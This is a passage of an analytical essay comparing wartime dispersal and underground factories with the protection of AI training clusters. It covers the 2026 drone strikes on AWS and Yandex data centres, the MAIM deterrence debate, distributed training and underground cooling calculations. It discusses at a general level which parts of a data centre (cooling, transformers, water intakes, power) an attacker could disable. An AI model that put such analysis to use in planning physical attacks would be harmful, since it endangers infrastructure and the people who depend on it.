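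Between 1979 and 1982 the army also sent 20,000 construction troops to Shenzhen. Naughton thinks that keeping groups of skilled people together made China's economic reforms more successful than the sudden changes in the Soviet Union. But the country had paid to move these people into the mountains and then had to pay to move many of them out. Some benefited more than others, and arguments over housing and status continued for decades.

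Factories and workers had also moved to Sichuan to escape the war with Japan, and industrial production there grew quickly. After 1945, most of the workers and many of the factories returned to the coast, and Sichuan's output fell. As with the Third Front, the interior lost much of its appeal as soon as the danger had passed.

### Whether the Third Front deterred an attack

Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union attacked China's industry, but there is little reason to credit the Third Front. Its factories were not yet working when the danger seemed greatest, in August 1964 and during the border clashes of 1969, so they could have done little to deter an attack. Construction had not begun in August 1964. By 1969 the Cultural Revolution had disrupted the first wave of construction, and the government ordered the second only in response to the clashes.

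The programme's secrecy also weakens its defenders' argument that it signalled China's determination to fight a long war. The government hid it so thoroughly that the People's Daily did not print the words "Third Front construction" until January 1978. Foreign intelligence services may have noticed the building work, but that would not prove that it influenced their governments. In 1965 and early 1966 Chinese officials publicly declared that they were ready for an American attack, which they could have done without moving factories.

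Other things could also have kept the peace. China tested its first atomic bomb in October 1964, and it had a huge army and a vast territory. The United States also wanted to avoid another land war with China after Korea. Proving that the Third Front kept the peace would require evidence that American or Soviet leaders had seriously planned an attack and dropped it because of the inland factories.

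The programme could still have been sensible as insurance, even though the feared war never came. The Chinese historian Chen Donglin, whom Meyskens cites, writes that ignoring even a small possibility of war would have been gambling with the nation's fate. But the plants had to be useful if war did come, and many could not have supplied an army. Naughton doubts that small, half-finished factories would have been much use after a nuclear attack, and the large cities would have remained exposed in any case. In his view, the Third Front never provided any concrete military benefit.

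Meyskens is more sympathetic. He allows that China may have overreacted, but points out that the United States and the Soviet Union were building enough nuclear weapons to destroy the world many times over. That makes the decision easier to understand, but it doesn't make the factories more useful. A smaller programme of well-placed plants that worked would have prepared China for war better than hundreds of rushed ones.

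Naughton writes that people in China now discuss the Third Front everywhere, often with nostalgia, but that asking whether it was worth the cost is still taboo. After a policy meeting in July 2024, the Communist Party leadership promised to develop a "strategic hinterland" and prepare back-ups for key industries. The South China Morning Post reports that some observers call this a new third front, although its main purpose appears to be economic security.

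## Data centres under attack and underground today

Data centres came under air attack in two wars in 2026. Iranian drones hit Amazon's sites in the Gulf from March, and by October Russia and Ukraine were striking each other's data centres. One of the Russian sites housed machines for training an AI model, though not a frontier model.

### The strikes of 1 March 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February, and Iran retaliated against Israel and the Gulf states that host American bases. On 1 March, Iranian drones damaged three data centres of Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing and storage. Two were in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and one was in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which advises the data-centre industry, considered this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone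 strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

AWS reported that drones had "directly struck" the two UAE sites and that another had landed near its Bahrain site. According to the company's notice, quoted in AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), the strikes damaged the structures and disrupted the power supply, and water from firefighting caused further damage in some places. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed they chose the Bahrain site because AWS hosted American military work there, and AWS would not comment.

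The only detailed damage figures are third-hand. Centrum.cz's Czech news article *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu* (2026) relays them from an internal AWS document that Business Insider obtained. In the building that took a direct hit, 14 racks (cabinets) of rented-out servers stopped working and the damage affected five more. Water got in and the cooling failed. A second building took an indirect hit and had a small fire, and a third had only local network trouble. This account of one direct hit doesn't quite match AWS's public statement that drones hit two UAE sites directly. Centrum.cz places the buildings in Dubai, while Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* places them in Abu Dhabi.

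If the count is roughly right, the drones shut down a whole data centre while disabling only a small number of its computers. The count may be early, and AWS may have found more damage later. But the pattern fits the warning in Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) that an attacker can take a large cluster offline by disabling its cooling, transformers or generators. German steelworks were vulnerable in the same way.

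The outages affected the delivery company Careem, two payments firms and three large UAE banks. AWS advised customers to restore their systems from backups in other parts of the world, "ideally in Europe", according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. Careem moved its work overnight and announced the next day that its services were fully back. AP judged the disruption localised and limited compared with earlier worldwide AWS outages caused by software faults.

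Repairing the buildings was much slower than moving the work. From the start, AWS expected recovery to be "prolonged", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). At the end of April, AWS still expected to need several more months.

### Why spare zones did not save the Gulf sites

AWS already disperses its data centres. It has 39 regions worldwide, each with at least three availability zones. A zone is one or more data centres with their own power, cooling and network connections. If a zone fails, the others in the region are supposed to take over. The zones in a region are all within 100 kilometres of each other, so that data can pass between them with very little delay.

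The two Gulf regions fared as follows:

| Zone | Early March 2026 | Mid-September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UAE, first zone | Running, but strained by extra traffic | Affected; recovery work continuing |
| UAE, second zone | Offline | Beyond recovery |
| UAE, third zone | Offline | Affected; recovery work continuing |
| Bahrain, zone near the drone strike | Offline after a power problem | Beyond recovery |
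| Bahrain, rest of the region | Running | Beyond recovery |

The March entry for the first UAE zone comes from Halverson's *Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers highlight tech's exposure*. AWS later listed the zone among those affected, but it is unclear when or how its problems began.

Drone activity disrupted AWS's Bahrain region again on 24 March, and a fire broke out at a site associated with AWS on 1 April. Later that month AWS lost a second zone, which took the entire region offline. In July Iran claimed to have destroyed the company's main hub there with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). Since the region was already offline, it is hard to tell how much the missiles added to the disruption.

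On 15 September AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in the second UAE zone. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that most customers had already moved. AWS added that the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand", according to Reuters' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. The company promised another update on Bahrain in early 2027, almost a year after the first strike.

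AWS had dispersed its data centres across zones to protect against fires and power cuts. The zones were poor protection against military attack because an enemy whose drones can reach one zone can usually reach another 50 kilometres away on the same night. If accidents disabled any given zone on one day in a thousand, for example, and were independent, two given zones would fail on the same day only about once in a million days. Failures caused by an attack are not independent, so that calculation no longer holds.

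The war also slowed the repairs. Workers had to mend the structure, dry it out and replace electrical and cooling equipment while further attacks were possible. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route into the Gulf, made heavy equipment slower and more expensive to bring in.

Distance did protect customers. A company with a copy of its data in Europe could carry on there, because AWS had spare servers outside Iran's reach, whereas German firms in the Second World War had to move their machines. However, these customers needed only a small share of AWS's worldwide capacity. A developer that lost a very large training cluster could restore its data just as easily but might not find another cluster of that size to rent.

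The Gulf sites were ordinary commercial buildings serving many customers, with guards, fences and cameras to keep out intruders. The strikes therefore show how little it takes to stop an unhardened data centre, but they are not evidence of how a hardened one would have fared.

### The attacks on Yandex

Russia struck data centres and telecommunications sites in Ukraine in September and October 2026, some of them in central Kyiv. Some of the data centres suspended operations, and one attack temporarily cut off internet access for 100,000 households. Ukraine then attacked Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, in what President Volodymyr Zelensky called a "tit-for-tat response", according to *Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia* (2026).

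Ukrainian drones hit three Yandex data centres in four days. The first was at Sasovo, south-east of Moscow, on the night of 7 October. Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company's supercomputers* (2026) reported a fire, a complete halt to operations and no injuries. The second attack, on 9 October, disabled part of a site in the Kaluga region, and the third, on 11 October, shut down a data centre at Vladimir. Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*, counted six Yandex data centres in all, while Reuters counted five, so the attacks disabled all or part of at least half of them.

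The raid on Sasovo is the closest thing so far to an attack on a training cluster. Yandex said in 2021 that the site housed two of the three supercomputers it used to train its language model, YandexGPT. Centrum.cz's *Úder dronů na ruská datová centra* gives their speeds as 29.4 and 20.0 petaflops (quadrillions of calculations a second). The third machine, at Vladimir, ran at 20.6. Sasovo therefore held about 70 per cent of the three machines' combined capacity, and a single night's raid stopped the whole site.

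These were small machines by the standards of 2026. They used Nvidia's A100 chips, and the fastest of them had fallen from 19th place in the world rankings in 2021 to somewhere between 101st and 200th, because sanctions prevented Yandex from upgrading it.

Yandex has declined to say whether the attacks damaged the supercomputers. T-invariant, a Russian opposition outlet, claims that all three are out of action. According to UA.NEWS's *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026), which relays T-invariant's investigation, the sites cooled their servers with outside air, the fans drew in soot that caused short circuits, and cleaning the servers could take up to half a year. Nobody has independently confirmed this, and a Ukrainian outlet has an interest in presenting the raids as a success. But the mechanism is plausible, and a data centre that drew in unfiltered air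 would be vulnerable to it even underground or beneath a thick roof.

It isn't certain that Ukraine was aiming at the computers in the first raid. The Sasovo data centre stands on the grounds of a former machine-tool works, next to workshops and a foundry that serve the Russian arms industry, and Meduza noted that the neighbouring plant might have been the target. There is much less doubt about the Kaluga attack, because Zelensky confirmed that Ukraine had struck the site.

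Yandex's customers found it harder to recover than AWS's customers did. Alexander Savitsky, who runs a dating app with 8,000 users, could not reach his backup because it was also in Yandex's cloud. Yandex arranged for other providers in the Russian market to take over some clients' data and services. One investment analyst thought the company could shift work to its remaining data centres, but not if the attacks continued.

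Replacing the hardware may be the hardest part. Yandex could not say whether it could restore its Sasovo data centre at all, and sanctions make advanced chips scarce and very expensive in Russia. The Ukrainian military news site Militarnyi considers only two of Russia's six largest supercomputers relatively well protected. Both belong to the bank Sber and stand near Moscow, and Militarnyi bases its judgement on the capital's air defences rather than on the buildings.

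### What owners and governments did next

The UAE has made the most ambitious plans to protect its data centres. In 2025 it announced a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi covering 26 square kilometres. G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the project with American partners. Officials began reviewing the design soon after the first Iranian attacks, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, which cites six unnamed people. Four of them expected a network of data centres across the country instead of a single campus.

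Besides dispersal, officials were considering putting some of the buildings underground and facilities with the most sensitive data, such as military data, inside mountains. Most of the UAE is flat desert, but it has mountains in the north and north-east. Officials were also considering interceptors against drones and missiles, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete, and extra backup power and cooling.

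None of these changes was final, and Reuters could not establish how they would affect costs or timetables. G42 said work was going to plan. The first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, was expected to go ahead on the original site with some added protection.

Spreading the campus out would limit what Iran could destroy in one raid, but every site would still be within Iran's range, and the UAE would have more sites to defend. AWS's experience suggests that dispersal works best if some of the sites are beyond the enemy's range, which is impossible inside a country as small as the UAE.

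Concealment has already failed at Stargate UAE. Its location was not public, but in April Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of its supposed location. Two people familiar with the project confirmed that the site was near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack. Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at the University of Notre Dame, told AP that large data centres are hard to hide.

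Work on more than $100 billion of AI projects in the Gulf has generally continued despite the attacks, although insurance costs have risen sharply, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). But Iran has kept up its threats. In March the Revolutionary Guards published a list of 18 companies they might attack, including G42, and in October the speaker of Iran's parliament threatened governments and investors that help certain AI firms.

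Companies may be more cautious than the building work suggests. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that OpenAI had not signed a lease at the UAE campus, where observers had expected it to take a fifth of the capacity. OpenAI told Reuters that it was making good progress. The attacks may not be the reason for the delay.

Ukraine's digital minister has said that the country is also moving digital infrastructure underground, but he gave no sizes or locations. Some of it may be telecommunications equipment or government servers, which need far less space and power than a training cluster.

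Brookings is doubtful about hardening. It describes reinforced buildings, underground sites, jamming and air defences as available but expensive, and warns that they may not stop sustained swarms of cheap drones or protect the power supply outside. The paper sets out questions for later research and gives no cost figures or test results to support this judgement. It also notes that AI services that answer users in real time work better near those users, but training can take place almost anywhere. The United States could therefore keep its training clusters at home, out of range, if it can build enough power supply and grid connections there.

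### Underground data centres and the largest AI sites

Companies have built data centres in disused mines, Cold War bunkers and caves in the United States, China and Europe. Examples include Pionen, in a former civil-defence cavern in Stockholm, a data centre in Norway's Lefdal mine, and Tencent's data centre in tunnels in Guizhou, a former Third Front province. All three opened before the current race to build AI training clusters. They show that servers can run underground, but not that a frontier cluster could.

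The scale of the largest AI data centres makes them difficult to put underground. In September 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, ranked Colossus 2, owned by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, as the largest operational AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts. Nearly all of a data centre's electricity turns into heat, so Colossus 2 at full power would give off more than 200 times as much heat as the American underground military installations of the 1950s.

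Owners' capacity figures often include space that nobody has equipped yet. The owners of the UAE campus announced 5 gigawatts and began building 1, of which they expected 200 megawatts to be running in 2026. That first part would be about a fifth the size of Colossus 2, while the finished campus would be more than five times its size. The owner of a mine or tunnel may likewise advertise what its halls could hold when full. The useful figure for comparison with Colossus 2 is the power that the servers inside are drawing now.

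Neither the reporting on the Gulf and Russian attacks nor Brookings identifies a frontier training cluster that is already underground or hardened against bombs, and the UAE's underground buildings are still only proposals. The lack of a named example is weak evidence that no such cluster exists, because these sources cover attacks and policy and are not surveys of the world's clusters. The evidence is stronger for the largest sites, whose power lines and cooling equipment would be hard to hide. A government could put a smaller cluster in an old bunker without the public finding out. Even at a known site, outsiders may not be able to tell how strong the buildings are. When Reuters asked about changes to the UAE campus, G42 referred to "security, resilience and operational standards" but gave no details.

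## Comparing war factories with AI training clusters

Whether a state should bury or scatter its training clusters is part of a wider argument about Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025. They expect rivals to sabotage the AI projects of any state close to a decisive lead, first through covert operations and cyberattacks and then, if those failed, through strikes on data centres. They also want states to keep this threat credible, because it gives each a reason to slow down. The threat works only while the data centres remain vulnerable, so protecting them would undermine the scheme.

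### The dispute over hardening

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that this vulnerability will last for some time. They write that frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to put underground easily, and that protecting a project against every kind of attack would take enough time and effort to make it less competitive. They also argue that a state that hardened its data centres while refusing inspections and talks would give its rivals "ample confirmation" that it was hostile. They therefore advise states not to harden in ways that others could see as a drastic escalation.

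Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that AI clusters are so vulnerable. An owner can rebuild a destroyed data centre or move the training elsewhere. A determined state could also put its clusters underground, hide them or spread one training run among many sites. A threat to attack is a weaker deterrent if the attacker can't be confident of success. They suggest that the United States could harden its AI projects, make their progress hard to judge and promise massive retaliation. They call this risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed limits.

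Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND made a related criticism in 2025. Mazarr restates it in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, saying that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He recommends that each side promise not to attack the other's AI projects, and that it hide, disperse and harden its own.

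The two sides are partly counting different things. Shutting down AI work across a large country might well require strikes on hundreds of sites, but stopping one training run requires hitting only one cluster or the substation that feeds it. A few drones were enough to stop unprotected sites in the Gulf. The developer could restart the run on another cluster, however, so an attacker would have to keep striking to hold a rival back for long, just as the Allies had to bomb Leuna repeatedly.

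Partial protection might also make a crisis more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect security at frontier projects to improve, partly because developers can use AI to find and fix flaws in their own software. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, a state that wanted to deter its rival could threaten only missile strikes, the form of sabotage most likely to start a war. It might then fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed that the most advanced model so far was being trained there.

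Delaney writes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that underground sites or distributed training might let the United States carry on under attack, but that building them would take time and money and might allow China to catch up. He estimates about a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down if China expected to lose its power and had begun sabotage, partly because he thinks China could do real damage without nuclear weapons.

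These writers mostly compare AI with nuclear deterrence, and none bases the argument on wartime industry. Hendrycks and Khoja also mention American action against Iran's nuclear programme, part of which is under a mountain, but they don't discuss how well the mountain protected it. The wartime record can help answer some of the practical questions they leave open, if a training cluster resembles a war factory in the ways that matter to those questions.

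### What survives a hit

German factories recovered quickly partly because machine tools are very hard to destroy. Electrical equipment fared worst, according to the US Strategic Bombing Survey. A big fire nearby would ruin motors and controls, so the Survey's staff thought incendiaries did more damage to aircraft plants than the same weight of high explosive.

A training cluster is almost entirely electrical equipment. Water and soot can ruin servers that a blast misses, so a cluster would probably recover less well from a direct hit or a serious fire than a machine shop did. Delaney also mentions that a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, a danger that lathes didn't face in 1944, could damage the power grid and electronic circuits, including those in data centres, over a very wide area. Rock would partly shield the chips, but the grid outside would still fail.

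The chips may nevertheless survive an attack on the equipment around them. When cooling stops, servers shut down automatically to prevent damage, and they can restart once it returns. An attacker who hits the pumps or transformers therefore delays the owner without destroying the chips, the most valuable part of the site. The delay could be long, because large transformers often take more than a year to arrive.

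Replacing lost chips would be harder than replacing lost machine tools. Germany had far more tools than it was using, but Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a powerful state could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Chips are, however, light relative to their value. One of Nvidia's recent racks weighs about a tonne and a half and costs millions of dollars, so a convoy of lorries could move much of a cluster's value before an attack. If the new halls did not yet have power and cooling, though, the owner would lose the use of the machines, as Japan's aircraft firms did.

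Bombs and missiles have also become far more accurate since the Second World War. Many guided weapons now land within a few metres of the aiming point, so one missile can hit a target that once took a large formation of bombers. Small surface sites therefore gain less protection from their size, and the entrances, cables and water intakes of underground sites are at greater risk.

### Dividing the work and saving it

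Dispersal suited aircraft production because workers could make wings in one town and tails in another, and managers could stockpile both before moving a workshop. A training run has no parts that can be made separately and stockpiled. Each chip does a small share of each step's calculation, and a half-finished step has no value by itself. Every few seconds the chips combine their results and adjust the model, and in the usual method none can start the next step until this is done.

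During training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model and everything else needed to resume. After a failure, they go back to the latest checkpoint and lose only the work done since. Meta reported that in 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, the job stopped 466 times, mostly because of hardware faults. The cluster still spent more than 90 per cent of that time on useful training.

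An attack on a training cluster is much less likely to destroy work already done than an attack on a war factory was in 1944, as long as the developer keeps a checkpoint somewhere else. If the developer saves a checkpoint every hour and has a second cluster ready, it loses up to an hour of computing plus the time needed to restart. If it has no second cluster, the checkpoint survives, but training can't resume until the developer gets enough chips elsewhere.

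A finished model is also easy to save, since the developer can copy its files to any number of places. Bombing the Mittelwerk would have prevented future rockets, whereas bombing a cluster the day after training ended would not remove the model. Losing the cluster could still limit what the owner does with the model. Hendrycks and Khoja worry most about a state that uses huge numbers of AI systems to do AI research, and running those systems takes a great deal of compute.

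### Training across distant sites

Developers have begun to divide training runs among distant sites, which is the nearest equivalent to dispersing factories. The main obstacle is that links between cities carry far less data than links inside a building. Google DeepMind introduced one solution, called DiLoCo, in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps before the sites combine the results, so they exchange data hundreds of times less often than in ordinary training.

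This can waste compute in two ways. Chips may stand idle while they wait for distant sites, and the copies may drift apart between exchanges, so that each calculation improves the model less. The American start-up Prime Intellect measured the waiting time in late 2024, when it trained a model with 10 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) on up to 112 chips. The chips were busy 96 per cent of the time when all were in the United States, and 83 per cent when spread over three continents. In March 2025 Google researchers reported that the loss from training separate copies, which can drift apart, shrank as models grew, in tests on models with up to 10 billion parameters.

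Later projects were larger. In May 2025 Prime Intellect released a 32-billion-parameter model that it had improved by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns from those that score well. Chips that generate answers don't need to communicate constantly, so this work is easier to disperse. In March 2026 Covenant-72B's developers reported training the 72-billion-parameter model over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens (word fragments).

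These runs were still tiny compared with what a frontier cluster can do. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, or roughly 5 × 10²³ operations for Covenant-72B. A 946-megawatt site, the size of Colossus 2, could run perhaps half a million recent chips. If each sustained 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the site would perform that many operations in about a quarter of an hour. The experiments show that the method works over long distances, but not how efficient it would be at frontier scale.

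Large companies have instead used a few very big sites with much faster links. In November 2025 Microsoft said it had connected new data centres in Wisconsin and Georgia, roughly 700 miles apart, with a dedicated fibre network so that they could work on the same training job. The company wanted more power and land than one place could offer. An attacker would still have only a few large targets, although they would be much farther apart than Amazon's zones in the Gulf.

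Distributed training can withstand the loss of a site better than Germany's dispersed aircraft industry could. An aircraft could not be finished without its wings, so the loss of one small workshop could stop final assembly. With a method like DiLoCo, every site trains a complete copy of the model on its own share of the data. If an attack destroys one of twenty sites, the other nineteen can continue at about 95 per cent of the previous speed.

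The sites would still share some weaknesses. Fibre cables would link them as railways linked the factories, and Delaney lists cutting these cables among the covert attacks a rival might try. Operators can reroute data more easily than goods trains, and a site that loses contact for a few hours can keep training its own copy of the model. A shared electricity grid is more worrying, because one successful attack on it could stop many sites at once.

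### Spare capacity and supplies

German aircraft firms added shifts to make up for much of the production they lost when they dispersed. A training cluster can't make up lost time this way because its chips are so expensive that the owner already tries to keep them running day and night. Any interruption therefore immediately reduces the amount of computing done.

The compute that developers use to answer customers' requests and run experiments is another reserve. Brookings reports that these uses appear to account for a growing share of spending that training once dominated. After an attack, a government could order companies to give this capacity to the most important training run. Customers would lose services and companies would lose revenue, much as German farmers went without nitrogen so that munitions plants could have it. The reserve is useful only if the chips are suitable for training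 and have good enough links to one another.

A country that is adding compute quickly will also replace some of its losses with new clusters. Similarly, German aircraft production rose during the raids of early 1944 because firms had ordered materials and started making parts months before. In both cases, an attacker who looks only at the damage will overestimate how far the defender has fallen behind.

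Protected factories in Germany often stopped for lack of coal, parts or transport. Daimler-Benz's factory in a mine at Neckarelz needed steel by rail every week, and would have been far easier to keep open if it had not. An AI training cluster has much simpler day-to-day needs, which are electricity, cooling and data, and its product leaves through a cable.

The cluster's need for power is harder to meet. A 946-megawatt site running for a week on diesel generators that produced four kilowatt-hours per litre would burn about 40 million litres. An owner could store much less fuel by using the generators only to save a checkpoint and shut down safely, which would preserve the model but halt training until the grid returned. A state that wanted to continue training through a long attack on its grid would also have to protect power stations and their fuel, which Germany mostly failed to do.

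### An illustration: 946 megawatts in the Mittelwerk

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier data centres cannot easily go underground because of their size and heat. A calculation based on two real places suggests that heat is the bigger obstacle. The calculation is illustrative, since nobody has proposed such a site, and it assumes that all the power becomes heat inside the hill.

The Mittelwerk had about 1,000,000 square feet (93,000 square metres) of working space. If Colossus 2 ran there at 946 megawatts, it would release about 10 kilowatts of heat per square metre. Space would not be the main difficulty, because Nvidia's recent racks draw about 120 kilowatts each. The site would hold about 7,900 of them, with nearly 12 square metres of floor for each rack and its supporting equipment.

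The coolant flow needed to remove the heat equals the power divided by both the coolant's temperature rise and the heat a cubic metre of it absorbs per degree. A cubic metre of air absorbs about 1.2 kilojoules per degree, and a cubic metre of water about 4,200.

| Way of removing the heat | Flow needed | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Air warmed by 15 °C | 52,000 cubic metres a second | Wind of about 320 metres a second in the main tunnels |
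| Water warmed by 10 °C | 23 cubic metres a second | One pipe about 3 metres across, with water moving at 3 metres a second |
| Evaporating water in cooling towers | 0.4 cubic metres a second | Towers on the surface and a constant supply of fresh water |

Air could not cool a training cluster in the Mittelwerk. If it entered through two of the main entrances and left through the other two, it would have to move at close to the speed of sound. The site would also need more than 600 fans like the one engineers installed for the underground refinery at Porta Westfalica, which moved about 83 cubic metres a second.

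Water cooling makes an underground training cluster possible. Builders could run the water pipe into the hill, and Sweden has already put full-sized power station boilers inside a mountain at Stenungsund. A steam power station usually discards more heat than it delivers as electricity, so engineers have experience of removing very large amounts of heat from underground sites.

But the site still has to release its heat at the surface. A plant cooled by a river or the sea needs an intake and an outlet, and satellites with infrared sensors may be able to detect the warm water. Cooling towers use much less water, but they stand in the open and give off plumes of vapour. An attacker could stop the cluster by destroying the intake, the outlet or the towers, without damaging the chips.

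Storing the heat underground during an attack would work only briefly. The underground reservoir in the American experiment of the 1950s absorbed 1.8 megawatts for 117 hours. At 946 megawatts, it would last less than 15 minutes.

If the same load were dispersed across twenty sites, each would draw about 47 megawatts and need just over one cubic metre of water a second. Many more mines and tunnels could supply that much water, and each outlet would be harder to notice. A state might therefore do better with several modest underground sites than one enormous one, provided training across distant sites became efficient enough at that scale.

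### Building time and ageing chips

While a state digs tunnels, it can run its chips in ordinary buildings, then buy newer ones when the tunnels are ready. But the tunnels may by then be suited to an older generation of chips. A rack of four of Nvidia's eight-chip servers from 2022 drew about 40 kilowatts, and the company's racks from two years later drew about 120. A tunnel planned for the older servers would have needed three times as much power and cooling in the same space to hold the new ones. More powerful bombs made Sweden's aircraft hangars outdated, but newer computing equipment could do the same to an underground data centre even if no new weapon appeared.

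German machine tools aged much more slowly than AI chips do. A lathe built in 1938 was still useful in 1945, so a firm that lost a year to dispersal resumed production with roughly the same capacity. An AI developer that lost a year would find its rivals using more and better chips.

Delay is expensive even without a military rival. In a financial model by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the time a data centre takes to get power has the largest effect on its returns, ahead of energy costs and tax incentives. Underground construction would add to that time, unless the builders could dig while they waited for a grid connection.

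A state competing for the lead in AI could probably bear the extra cost of building underground more easily than the extra months or years. Miller (2026), in *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers*, describes such facilities as a specialised and expensive niche, but chips account for most of the cost of an AI data centre, and building underground doesn't raise their price. Suppose buildings, power and cooling make up a third of the total. If building in newly cut rock added 44 per cent to that third, as American planners estimated in the 1950s for a precision factory, the whole project would cost about 15 per cent more. This figure is rough, and heavy cooling underground could easily raise it.

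### Hiding from satellites

Germany's forest factories stayed hidden partly because photographic aircraft could visit only occasionally, and a wooden hut under trees gave them little to see.

A large data centre is far easier to find than a wartime factory was. Commercial satellites can photograph the same place repeatedly, and the builders have to bring in a high-voltage line, a substation and cooling equipment. Excavation also leaves visible spoil. A state might still conceal a site of a few tens of megawatts in an existing mine or beside a factory that already uses a lot of power. A state that dispersed its clusters could combine these methods, as German planners did, but it would have fewer hiding places because of satellites.

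Activity inside the building is much harder to see. The Allies could estimate V-weapon output closely, partly because rockets are large and have to leave the factory. From outside, a cluster training a new model may look the same as one serving customers. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states will find it harder to observe each other's progress than MAIM's proponents allow. Wildeford and Delaney add that even when development is open, a rival may not be able to tell how dangerous a model is.

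A rival may know where a training cluster is without knowing whether it needs to attack it. This can be the worst combination for the defender, because the enemy has an easy target and is left to imagine what is inside. The German rocket programme faced a milder version of this problem. Secrecy did not protect Peenemünde once the Allies had located it and begun to fear what it was producing.

Hendrycks and Khoja want states to reduce this uncertainty through inspections and other ways of verifying what a data centre is being used for. Burying clusters would make inspection harder only if the owner kept inspectors out. A state could in principle harden a site against missiles and still let foreign experts check how the chips were used, although a government that feared attack might not trust them with details of its defences.

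### Making a rival dig

The Survey wrote in the summary of its aircraft report that strategic bombing "would have paid its cost" even if it had only forced the German aircraft industry to disperse. Its staff counted among Germany's losses both the disruption of moving and the millions of man-hours spent on underground works. If the Survey was right, a threat that makes a rival bury or scatter its compute may slow the rival down before anyone attacks.

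Hendrycks and Khoja make much the same argument without the wartime example. They write that an aggressive state would have to spend heavily to harden its AI projects even if no sabotage took place, leaving it less for research. Delaney likewise thinks that a successful defence could make the leading state lose its lead. Sweden and China show that states will spend a great deal on protection against attacks that never come, although neither the Soviet Union nor the United States seems to have intended to cause that spending.

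The Survey's remark only weakly supports all this. The summary doesn't compare the losses from dispersal with the cost of the bombing campaign. The staff also judged that Germany would probably have lost at least as many aircraft without dispersal. If so, dispersal was a sensible response to the raids because it avoided something worse. The war also ended before most of the underground plants were ready. Germany had paid for them but got almost no production from them, so its experience shows the burden of protection more clearly than the benefit.

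How much digging slows an AI developer depends largely on whether it stops other work to dig. Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind the United States in AI in 2025. German engineers nearly finished the refinery at Porta in about seven months, in a quarry that builders had already enlarged, while Saab took 33 months to build its factory in new rock. At either pace, a developer with a six-month lead would lose it by suspending training until its tunnels were finished. If it kept training above ground, it would give up only the money, engineers and electrical equipment it diverted to the tunnels. These are scarce, but diverting them might delay it by only weeks.

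A state could also accept the delay willingly. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient so that the country can avoid a strategic disaster whatever course the technology takes. They say their plan is not a way to win the race to advanced AI. Mazarr bases a similar case on the Cold War, when each side felt safer because enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack. A government that accepts this reasoning would regard a slower but secure AI programme as a success.

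Such a government could keep its largest clusters on the surface, store copies of its models in several protected places and maintain a smaller underground cluster to run and improve them after an attack. Japan protected its ammunition far more successfully than its factories, and model files are even easier to store than shells. The smaller cluster would still need power, cooling and a regular supply of new chips, and it might not be large enough to keep up with an undamaged rival.

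MAIM's supporters also face a difficulty, because a threat that drives a rival underground slows it during construction but leaves it harder to threaten once the tunnels are finished. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect deterrence to be temporary anyway, because better algorithms, better chips and distributed training will eventually make very large data centres unnecessary for progress beyond today's frontier. If either change is coming, a state that relies on sabotage has a reason to act before it happens. Large excavations take years and are visible from space, so that state could see its opportunity to attack disappearing. Nobody bombed Sweden's tunnels during construction, but Sweden was not trying to overtake the Soviet Union.
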